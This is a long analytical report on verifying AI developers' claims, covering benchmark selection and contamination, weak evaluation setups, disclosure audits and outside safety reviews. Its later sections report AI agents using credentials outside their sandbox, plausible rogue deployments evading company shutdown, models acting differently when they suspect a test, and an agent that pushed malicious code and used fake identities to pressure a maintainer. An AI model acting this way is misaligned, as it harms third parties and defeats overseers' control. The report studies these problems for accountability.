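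*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models and found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before the Llama 4 release. To see how much luck mattered, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, and their ratings differed by 17 points. If that gap is typical, the standard error of a rating is about 15 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 30 points from luck alone. A 30-point lead means winning 54% of the votes instead of half. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on one pair of copies.

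The organisers replied that they publish a rating only for a model that a company releases. They also compared choosing the best version to picking the best basketball player, which nobody considers a distortion. The comparison is partly right, since versions do differ in quality. If true quality varies between versions with a standard deviation of τ, and luck varies their ratings with a standard deviation of σ, luck accounts for σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's expected lead. When quality varies as much as luck does, half of the expected lead is real. Rating the winner only on new votes would remove the other half.

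Tuning a model to the voters' tastes may have mattered more than luck. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than a third between them. When the researchers trained a model on such data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company could train on this data to improve its leaderboard position without making the model better at anything else. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard, as they acknowledge. They proposed that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to about three versions at a time.

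Developers can select benchmarks as well as versions. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes the charts in OpenAI's November 2026 release post as "somewhat selected" to make the new models look cheap for their ability, and notes that some charts include only OpenAI's models. He writes "as always", since every developer picks its charts. Repeating the chosen tests can't correct for this selection, because each score may be accurate.

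### Different conditions, and the FrontierMath case

The best-known dispute over a published score concerned how the test was run and who had paid for it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI assembled with professional mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a model called o3 and said it had solved over 25% of the problems, while no other model had solved more than 2%. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

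Chance can't explain a gap of 15 points. OpenAI had probably used a set of 180 problems and Epoch used a later one of 290, so the gap has a standard error of under four points. The change of problems can't easily explain it either. Even if the larger set contained the smaller one and o3 failed every added problem, it would still have solved 45 of the 290, or nearly 16%, which is more than the roughly 10% Epoch measured.

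The scores probably differed mainly because OpenAI had used more computing and a different model. Its research chief had said when announcing the result that it came from "aggressive" computing settings, and the company's chart also showed a lower figure, close to what Epoch later found. OpenAI staff said they had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, also reported that the public o3 was a different model. OpenAI's number was therefore probably accurate for a system that customers could never buy, though few people who heard "25%" in December would have understood that.

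On the day of the o3 announcement, Epoch also disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known who was paying. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and apologised for not negotiating harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders can't verify that it kept this promise, but the released o3's score of 10% is some evidence that it did, because a model trained on the solutions would probably have scored much higher.

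Developers still compare models tested under unequal conditions. OpenAI published a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis* points out that Astra had an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's chart were tested under less favourable conditions. The adapter is legitimate if OpenAI's products work the same way, and the foundation behind the benchmark agreed that Astra was a real leap, but the chart could still exaggerate its size.

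Even which of two models scores higher can depend on the software they run in. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, which relays a TechCrunch report, covers ShellBench, a test of personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment called Pi but lost to it in Anthropic's Claude Code. One of Meta's models scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. A developer could truthfully report either result and still mislead customers who use the other environment. The model usually mattered more than the environment, though less so for the strongest models.

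Leaving out a few tasks has a smaller effect, and its maximum size can be calculated. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, OpenAI for a long time reported scores on only the 477 that ran reliably on its computers, while Anthropic usually used all 500. A model that solves 70% of the 477 would solve between 66.8% and 71.4% of the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

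The same arithmetic applies to Agents' Last Exam, on which OpenAI led Fable by 5.5 points. IBTimes UK reported that Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. If Fable had scored 60% on the other 113, full marks on those nine would have raised its score to only 63%. Full marks on the nine could have erased OpenAI's lead only if Fable had scored below about 25% on the rest.

### Problems that a repeat test would miss

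If a model saw the test questions during training, anyone who repeats the test will get the same inflated score. Suppose that a model can answer 60% of questions like those on the benchmark, and that it has also memorised the answers to a tenth of the actual questions. It will then score 10% plus 60% of the remaining 90%, which is 64%. The general formula is

inflated score = *a* + *c* × (1 − *a*)

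where *a* is the model's real accuracy and *c* is the share of questions it has memorised. The inflation shrinks as models improve, because a strong model would have got most of the memorised questions right anyway. People have posted GPQA's questions online, so Epoch's agreement with developers on that benchmark is no evidence that the scores are free of memorisation.

The best check on a published score is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. Some families of models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, but the then-leading models did about as well on both sets. Artificial Analysis also found little difference between scores on the public and private questions in its own test of factual knowledge.

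Leading developers haven't avoided the problem altogether, though. In early 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test it had helped create, partly because leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the original programmers' fixes from memory. The test's problems came from public code, so this could easily happen without anyone intending it.

Repeating a test also doesn't correct mistakes in the benchmark itself. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch's corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. So the earlier scores had understated the models' ability, while comparisons between models were still mostly sound. Errors in 42% of problems are alarming in a benchmark that professional mathematicians wrote and companies had cited for almost two years, although not every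 error in a problem changes its answer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch reviewed eight more benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information about the other four.

If 10% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will score about 90%. A score well above 90% would be a reason to suspect that the model had memorised the key, including its errors.

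On the corrected FrontierMath, very high scores are now credible. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier when Epoch ran it at maximum effort with Epoch's standard software. An older Anthropic model had scored below 10% as recently as early 2026. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on that tier, ten points above the score Epoch had already measured independently for Fable 5, an older model from a rival.

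### Scores that are too low

Developers can also understate what their models can do. A benchmark score shows only that a model can do at least that well, and a better setup might raise the score. A company selling a model has a strong incentive to look for the best setup. In February 2025 Anthropic published two scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, 62.3% with a simple setup and 70.3% with one that made many attempts in parallel and picked the most promising.

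The incentive reverses when the test is for a dangerous ability, because a low score helps the company argue that it can release the model. AI Lab Watch's June 2025 analysis, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, concludes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all got less out of their models in these tests than they could have, and published too little for outsiders to tell how much less. A related post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. Anthropic had concluded that the model could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, but on at least one of the tests behind that conclusion, the setup appeared to hold the model back substantially.

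A better test setup can greatly raise a model's score. In 2024 Meta published a set of cybersecurity tests, some of which measured whether models could exploit memory errors in software. The best scores Meta reported were 5% on one group of these tests and 24% on another. Two months later, members of Google's security team Project Zero reran the tests. They gave models a debugger and other tools that human experts use, more room to reason, and several attempts. The best scores rose to 100% and 76%. Meta's researchers seem simply to have used too weak a setup. They probably weren't trying to make Meta's products look harmless, since they had tested other companies' models too.

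Part of that increase came from allowing more attempts. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The 89% is the relevant figure if the user can tell which attempt worked, as someone trying to crash a program can. A person asking for a medical diagnosis can't tell which of ten answers is right, so the success rate of a single attempt is more relevant.

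Outsiders make the same mistake of running a model badly, often because they have less time with it and less experience of how it works best. When Epoch AI updated its method for running SWE-bench Verified in early 2026, its results moved closer to what developers had claimed, according to the newsletter Smol AI. At least part of the earlier gap therefore came from Epoch's method rather than from exaggeration by developers. When a developer's score is higher than an outsider's, the developer may have inflated it or the outsider may have run the model badly, and finding out which requires comparing the two setups.

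### From test scores to real work

Even a well-run benchmark uses tasks that are easy to set and grade. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI instead gave six models 11 tasks that its employees regularly do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it, and someone would have had to find the mistakes before fixing them. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones.

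A mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows how hard this checking can be. When asked to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models, it limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only its write-up would have had no obvious reason to doubt this. The models did better at clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than at ones requiring taste or judgement.

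By November the ranking had changed. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra still averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's own index of benchmark scores, so a buyer who looked only at the index would have thought them about equally useful. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

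Astra's result also differs from what its developer reported. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, the company's internal test based on projects in consulting, finance and design, IBTimes UK reports. On Epoch's 11 tasks, both versions averaged 65%. Eleven tasks are too few to measure a six-point gain, and the two tests cover different kinds of work, so Epoch's result doesn't refute OpenAI's. But nobody outside OpenAI can run GDPval v2 to find out why the results differ.

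Epoch's test has other weaknesses. It covers the work of one small research organisation, whose staff graded work that might one day replace their own. The standard describes what Epoch expects of employees, who may not always meet it. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task, which it now partly automates, after Fable 5.1 could do it in one try most of the time. Removing it makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but a finding that models fail every task then partly reflects which tasks remain.

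Developers have much more evidence about real work, because they can observe their own staff using the models. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If this is right, it matters more than almost any benchmark score, because it means AI is taking over a substantial part of the work of building AI.

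Outsiders can't repeat this measurement because they would need access to Anthropic's internal projects. The figure depends on what counts as leading a piece of work, and on whether a small bug fix counts as much as a month-long experiment. Anthropic also based the estimate on ratings by its own models. There is some reason to distrust these ratings, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. In October two other Epoch researchers wrote an Epoch AI article on whether AI can automate AI research, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

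The rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26% figure. If the same model applied the same rules to both months, a tendency to overrate Claude would have inflated both figures, and an increase from under 1% to 26% is too large for a modest bias to explain. This argument is weaker if Anthropic used a newer model to rate the later work.

Anthropic could make the claim much easier to check without publishing its research. It could let an outside reviewer examine 400 randomly chosen pieces of work under a confidentiality agreement. If both sides first agreed on what "led" means, the reviewer could estimate the share that Claude led to within about four percentage points.

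## Audits of disclosure documents, and interviews with those who write and read them

To repeat a developer's test, a reader has to know how the developer ran it. Several teams have read system cards and similar documents to see how often they include this information. These audits mostly show whether a reader could check a claim, not whether the claim is true.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury (2026) examined whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with each claim. Under a six-part scoring scheme, 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the test worked, and lack of access to what the developer had used to run it. Chaudhury rightly presents the audit as a proof of concept, because with only 61 claims, sampling error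 alone would allow a true share from about 13% to 33%, even if the claims were a random sample of what developers publish.

Mahule (2026), in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. Of these, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The same data could also be summarized as showing that about 80% of all the claims had at least some support.

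These figures aren't specific to the leading developers. Mahule used 68 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests other organisations' models. The two audits also assessed different things. A claim can be well supported but impossible to verify, for instance if a card describes in detail an internal test that nobody else can run.

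Neither audit gives the share of claims that are false. Even if all 13 verifiable claims in Chaudhury's sample are true, the share of true claims among all 61 could be anywhere from 21% to 100%. Published benchmark scores have mostly held up when outsiders repeated the tests, but developers have less reason to be careful with claims that nobody can check.

The *Evaluation Cards* database by Reuel and colleagues includes 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and outside testers had reported a score. The researchers checked whether these entries gave the basic test settings, mainly the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, and the maximum output length. On average, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of these settings and the outsiders' entries 16.6%. Across the whole database, 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed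 to repeat the test.

The zero probably understates how much developers disclose. A blank field means only that the setting didn't reach the database, and the developer may have published it elsewhere. Many of the database's results come from testing software that can log such settings automatically, which probably helps the outsiders. Some reasoning models don't let users set a temperature. The database's requirements are modest, though, because a tester who knew both settings would still need the exact prompts and software to reproduce a result.

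### What it takes to check one claim

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had used files or credentials from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 test scenarios, far less often than earlier models. This claim is fairly precise, but a reader would still need the following to check it.

| Information needed | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What counted as going outside the sandbox, and who or what judged each case | A stricter definition or a more careful judge could raise the rate |
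| The instructions the model received | Leaving the sandbox is worse if the instructions forbade it |
| Some example scenarios, and how Anthropic had weakened the sandbox | Readers could judge how closely the test resembled real work |
| The model version, effort setting, tools and number of attempts | A 3.1% chance per attempt becomes 27% over ten independent attempts |
| Whether older models faced the same scenarios under the same conditions | Otherwise the improvement could come from an easier test |
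| How often the model suspected a test, and how it behaved when it did | It might behave worse when it thinks the situation is real |
| The rate at which Anthropic would have called the risk higher | Otherwise nobody can tell whether the result affected the conclusion |

Sampling error is a minor problem here, and the definitions and conditions could easily matter more. If Anthropic ran each of 1,800 scenarios once, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2.3% to 3.9%.

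Readers can find answers to many of these questions in a long system card, but they would still have to trust the developer's count unless they could run the scenarios themselves. If all the scenarios were published, though, developers could train models on them and spoil the test. Claims without numbers are even harder to check. Before anyone could check OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", OpenAI would have to specify which scenarios it meant and how it measured safety.

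### The STREAM standard for biological and chemical tests

A reporting standard is a checklist of the information developers should disclose about an evaluation. STREAM, published in 2025, covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria include reporting the number of questions, how human experts scored, and which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

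In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the documents for three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these documents because they were among the most detailed at the time. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but it met only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

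For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three companies had done at least part of what was required, so each could have improved a good deal by copying the others. None of them gave an example question, fully described how it elicited its model's capabilities, or said what concrete result would have overturned its conclusions. The last omission persisted with later models, and Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about Anthropic's biology tests in November 2026.

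Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format with one right answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where the model must identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden the improvement. OpenAI did disclose the format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, but readers had no warning that the format might affect the comparison.

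Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its level was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. One of those comparisons favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. Even so, the comparison with experts is much more alarming than the one Google published.

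The scoring required judgement. Two of the three researchers usually rated each test separately, and all three then settled the disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. All three had helped to write STREAM, which did not exist when the companies published their reports. Three documents from spring 2025 can't represent the whole industry or current practice, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

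### Social impacts

Reporting on social impacts seems to have moved the other way. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties, on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 results with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

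That gap exaggerates the difference in quality. The researchers included a developer's report whatever it covered, and gave it a zero for each topic it left out. They found outside studies by searching for those topics, so a study that ignored a topic would rarely have lowered the outsiders' scores. The scale also measures detail rather than soundness, so a badly designed test could receive a 3 if it was described thoroughly.

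The decline over time is harder to explain away, because Reuel and colleagues found it within several companies. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the most recent one in the sample. Developers' average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later, though these averages cover only four and 11 models.

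They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that their organisation played down bias because of the political climate, and often ran evaluations only if they helped sell the product, affected business metrics "or if regulation forces us". Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject". Developers had reported environmental impacts before, so a lack of methods can't explain why they stopped. A lack of methods better explains the thin reporting on privacy and data labour, where interviewees said that good ways of measuring the impact hardly exist.

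### Scores for whole companies

The best-known measure of developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether 13 companies disclosed 100 kinds of information, and gave a point for each kind disclosed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

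Much of this rise and fall comes from changes in method. In 2024 the organisers began asking companies to submit reports written for the index, and companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 items each. The 2025 index had 55 new items and only nine unchanged ones, and the organisers had made some of the others stricter. Only seven companies submitted reports that year, down from 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the new criteria when it reports the fall, but a reader who sees only the title could miss them.

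Comparisons between companies are safer, since all were assessed on the same items in 2025. Meta fell by 29 points and OpenAI by 14, but Amazon fell by only two. Some information did disappear. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Two people scored each company on each item and initially agreed 89.4% of the time. That is good, but high agreement is easier to reach when most answers are "no", as they were here. Scores averaged about 31 at that stage, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed 57% of the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect, so differences of a few points between companies mean little.

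The companies then saw their draft scores and could clarify or add to their disclosures. These changes raised the average score by almost ten points. Companies with more staff to spare for this could gain more, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into responding.

The individual items are more useful than the total for judging how far outsiders can check a model's results. The table shows how many of the 13 companies published results on their flagship model, and how many also released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them.

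| Subject of the tests | Companies publishing results | Companies publishing code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 4 | 1 |
| Effect of safety measures | 3 | 0 |

No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so outsiders usually can't tell how much memorised answers raised a score.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used public information to score 16 companies on eight commitments made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 companies received zero.

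A zero here means that the company had published no evidence of keeping the promise, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score the same as one with no security. When Wan and colleagues later looked for the same kind of information, eight of their 13 companies disclosed it, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures. The two samples differ, but the result suggests that some companies leave information out because nobody has asked for it specifically.

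Companies can also change their promises. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, and gave no company a grade above C+. A company may fully keep a promise it has weakened, so a score for kept promises should take account of the original promise.

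### One form with several purposes

Audits can show that information is missing but not why, so *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) combined an audit with interviews. It examined a fact sheet from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments unconnected with STREAM. The fact sheet has 23 open-ended questions for companies selling AI products to governments, on topics such as training data and performance. More than 300 public bodies have used it.

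The researchers scored 39 completed fact sheets from 1, for little or no relevant information, to 3. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 sheets scoring 3. Twenty-two sheets scored 1 on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images".

The fact sheets were no better at reporting performance. Of the 39, 21 gave no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure. Another vendor claimed 90% accuracy in internal testing but didn't describe the test. One vendor answered the question about performance by citing a 70% to 90% cut in the time needed to write reports. That may be useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

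Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials. The coalition publishes completed fact sheets in a searchable register, so vendors treated the form partly as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Officials hoped to use the form to decide whether a product was safe and suitable for their city or agency. One official was especially concerned about training data because of the risk to women and people of colour.

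The two groups' views overlapped somewhat. Most of the vendors supported more rigorous evaluation, which could set a good product apart. Some officials cared more about results than technical details, and one mainly wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?" Both groups also doubted that agencies always had the expertise to interpret a detailed answer. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the AI expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data.

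Vendors gave several reasons for saying little. They feared legal trouble, especially those at small firms without lawyers, and they expected competitors to use public-records requests to obtain anything they wrote. One refused to describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Others didn't know the answers because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4 and had never seen the training data. When a large developer leaves something out of its system card, every company that builds on the model has to leave it out too.

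Eight of the nine vendor interviewees worked at organisations with 50 people or fewer, so their fears may not be typical of OpenAI or Google, which have large legal teams. But the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed at model developers also described reluctance to publish results that could cause legal or reputational trouble. The fact sheet was also public and largely voluntary. Vendors might reveal more on a confidential form, or less on one that carried penalties for mistakes, but the study didn't test either.

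Some officials got better information by talking to the vendor afterwards. One described a vendor that answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a "gotcha". Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to use the fact sheet to start such a conversation, and to add trials and independent tests before relying on a product. This is sensible for a city about to sign a contract, but a small law office with a monthly subscription can't expect OpenAI to answer its follow-up questions.

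### When developers have good reasons to withhold details

Security is the best reason for leaving something out of a disclosure document. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could help someone else do the same. Publishing test questions can also ruin a benchmark. *Don't Trust the Process*, a paper on methods for verifying AI companies' claims, lists trade secrets and privacy as other common justifications.

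Other reasons for withholding information protect the company more than the public. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that reporting risks could make it easier for injured customers to sue. Capability results carry less legal risk and help sell the model, which would explain why 12 companies published them and only four published risk results. The gap doesn't show that any particular company is hiding a bad result.

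Some of the details companies leave out don't seem dangerous, which suggests that security may not explain most omissions. Google left out human experts' scores that other researchers had already published, and repeating those is very unlikely to have helped a terrorist. Anthropic and Google have cited security for not disclosing some items in the transparency index, yet both described how they protect their model weights, which sounds at least as sensitive.

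IBM shows how much a company can disclose. It received all 34 of the index's points for information about how it built its model, and it revealed that one of its models had cost about $10 million. But IBM probably had less to lose than a company at the frontier, because that model was small and a detailed account of how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its best model would be far more valuable to competitors.

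Developers can often publish part of a sensitive detail. Reed and colleagues suggest giving one example question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in an earlier study of biological threats. A model trained on a single question would gain little from it, but experts could use the question to judge what the test measures. For elicitation methods too sensitive or valuable to publish, they propose that the developer show everything to an independent third party, who would state publicly whether the testing followed good practice. STREAM gives credit for withheld information when the developer explains that it is sensitive and a third party confirms that the withheld part meets the standard.

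This arrangement addresses concerns about security and trade secrets, as long as the third party can keep the information confidential. It helps much less when a company fears lawsuits or bad publicity, because a damaging result is harder to deny once an outsider has confirmed it.

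## Outside reviews of safety and risk claims

An outsider can rerun a benchmark, but no single test can determine whether a model's risk is low. A claim that the risk is low depends on test results, confidential facts about the company's safeguards, and judgements about events that have never happened. Reviewers therefore have to assess the whole argument, and the public has to decide how much to trust the reviewers.

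### What a claim of low risk contains

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents might act against the companies that build them. METR sorts the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). One can roughly combine the three by multiplying probabilities:

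risk = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(succeeds, if it tries)

In an invented example, a developer multiplies probabilities of 50%, 2% and 10% to get a risk of 0.1%. A reviewer who thinks the 2% should be 20%, but accepts the rest, gets a risk of 1%. Both might call their result "low", so the word can hide a tenfold disagreement.

Testers can measure a model's abilities fairly directly, but it is harder to find out whether the model would try something harmful, partly because rare behaviour takes many tests to detect. If 3,000 test runs produced no attempt at harm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. A company whose agents did 100,000 similar tasks a day might then have about 100 harmful attempts daily. Whether an attempt would succeed depends on the company's monitoring and security, which it has good reason not to describe in public.

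In 2025, Anthropic made an early attempt at a full argument of this kind, a pilot report concluding that the risk of sabotage by its models was "very low". According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, the analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The resulting 60 pages covered nine representative ways a model's actions could lead to catastrophe.

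Two teams reviewed the report, one inside Anthropic and one at METR. METR saw an unredacted version and a draft of the internal team's review. It also sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key employees. Anthropic wrote that both teams endorsed its assessment of the risk level while doubting some of the argument and evidence.

A reviewer who agrees with a conclusion but doubts some of the reasoning for it must be relying partly on other reasons, so readers need the review itself and not just its verdict. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, so readers could at least see where they had to trust METR.

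### METR's review of four companies

The *Frontier Risk Report* was more ambitious because it covered models that four companies used internally, including ones the public couldn't buy. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning text they produce before answering. The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

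METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and shut it down.

METR described several limits of its review. It relied on what each company provided. Any company could have withdrawn at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have told the public. Outsiders therefore can't tell from METR's silence whether a fifth company took part and left.

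The companies could also remove or anonymise any of their non-public information. METR promised to flag a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated that, apart from any exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to those conclusions. Readers can't check this judgement because they can't see what was removed.

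METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so a customer or regulator can't use the report to find out which of the four is safest.

If these pressures distorted the report, they probably made it more favorable to the companies. Its unwelcome finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is therefore more trustworthy than its reassuring finding about their robustness. The reassuring finding is also more likely to be out of date, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

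### How much alignment tests can show

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argued in 2026 that alignment assessments are less reliable than developers suggest in their system cards. Developers want to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, but they mostly observe it in tests. If the model behaves differently when it picks up signs that it is being tested, a good result is weaker evidence about ordinary use.

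How much a passed assessment should reassure a reader depends on how often a badly aligned model would also pass. Suppose a well-aligned model passes 90% of the time, and the reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is well aligned. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises that to 90% if a badly aligned model would pass 10% of the time, but only to 60% if it would pass 60% of the time. These percentages are invented. Nobody knows the real ones for current models, so readers can't calculate how much a pass should change their belief.

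Developers concede some of this criticism. Anthropic did so about Claude Mythos 5.2 but still rated the risk as low. It could defend that rating by noting that its argument also relies on safeguards and experience with earlier models. The criticism is strongest when a developer summarises its assessment in a few reassuring sentences and mentions such doubts only in the full card.

METR's approach depends less on alignment tests. METR accepted that agents plausibly had a motive, and it based its reassurance mostly on what they still could not do. This is reasonable while models lack the necessary abilities, but they are gaining those abilities quickly. As they do, arguments for low risk will have to depend more on safeguards and on evidence about what models are inclined to do, and the criticism of alignment tests applies most to that evidence.

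A bad result is still informative even if the model thought the situation was artificial. Most customers would want a model that doesn't attack people just because it guesses they aren't real. The UK government's testers reached a similar view after an incident in one of their exercises.

### One incident, two accounts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. To measure the models' full capabilities, it let them use the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

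On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. An agent running on Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It had also created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, states that investigators found no evidence of real-world harm.

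AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. The figures below come from its report, but the last row and the number of affected Mythos 5 runs were calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

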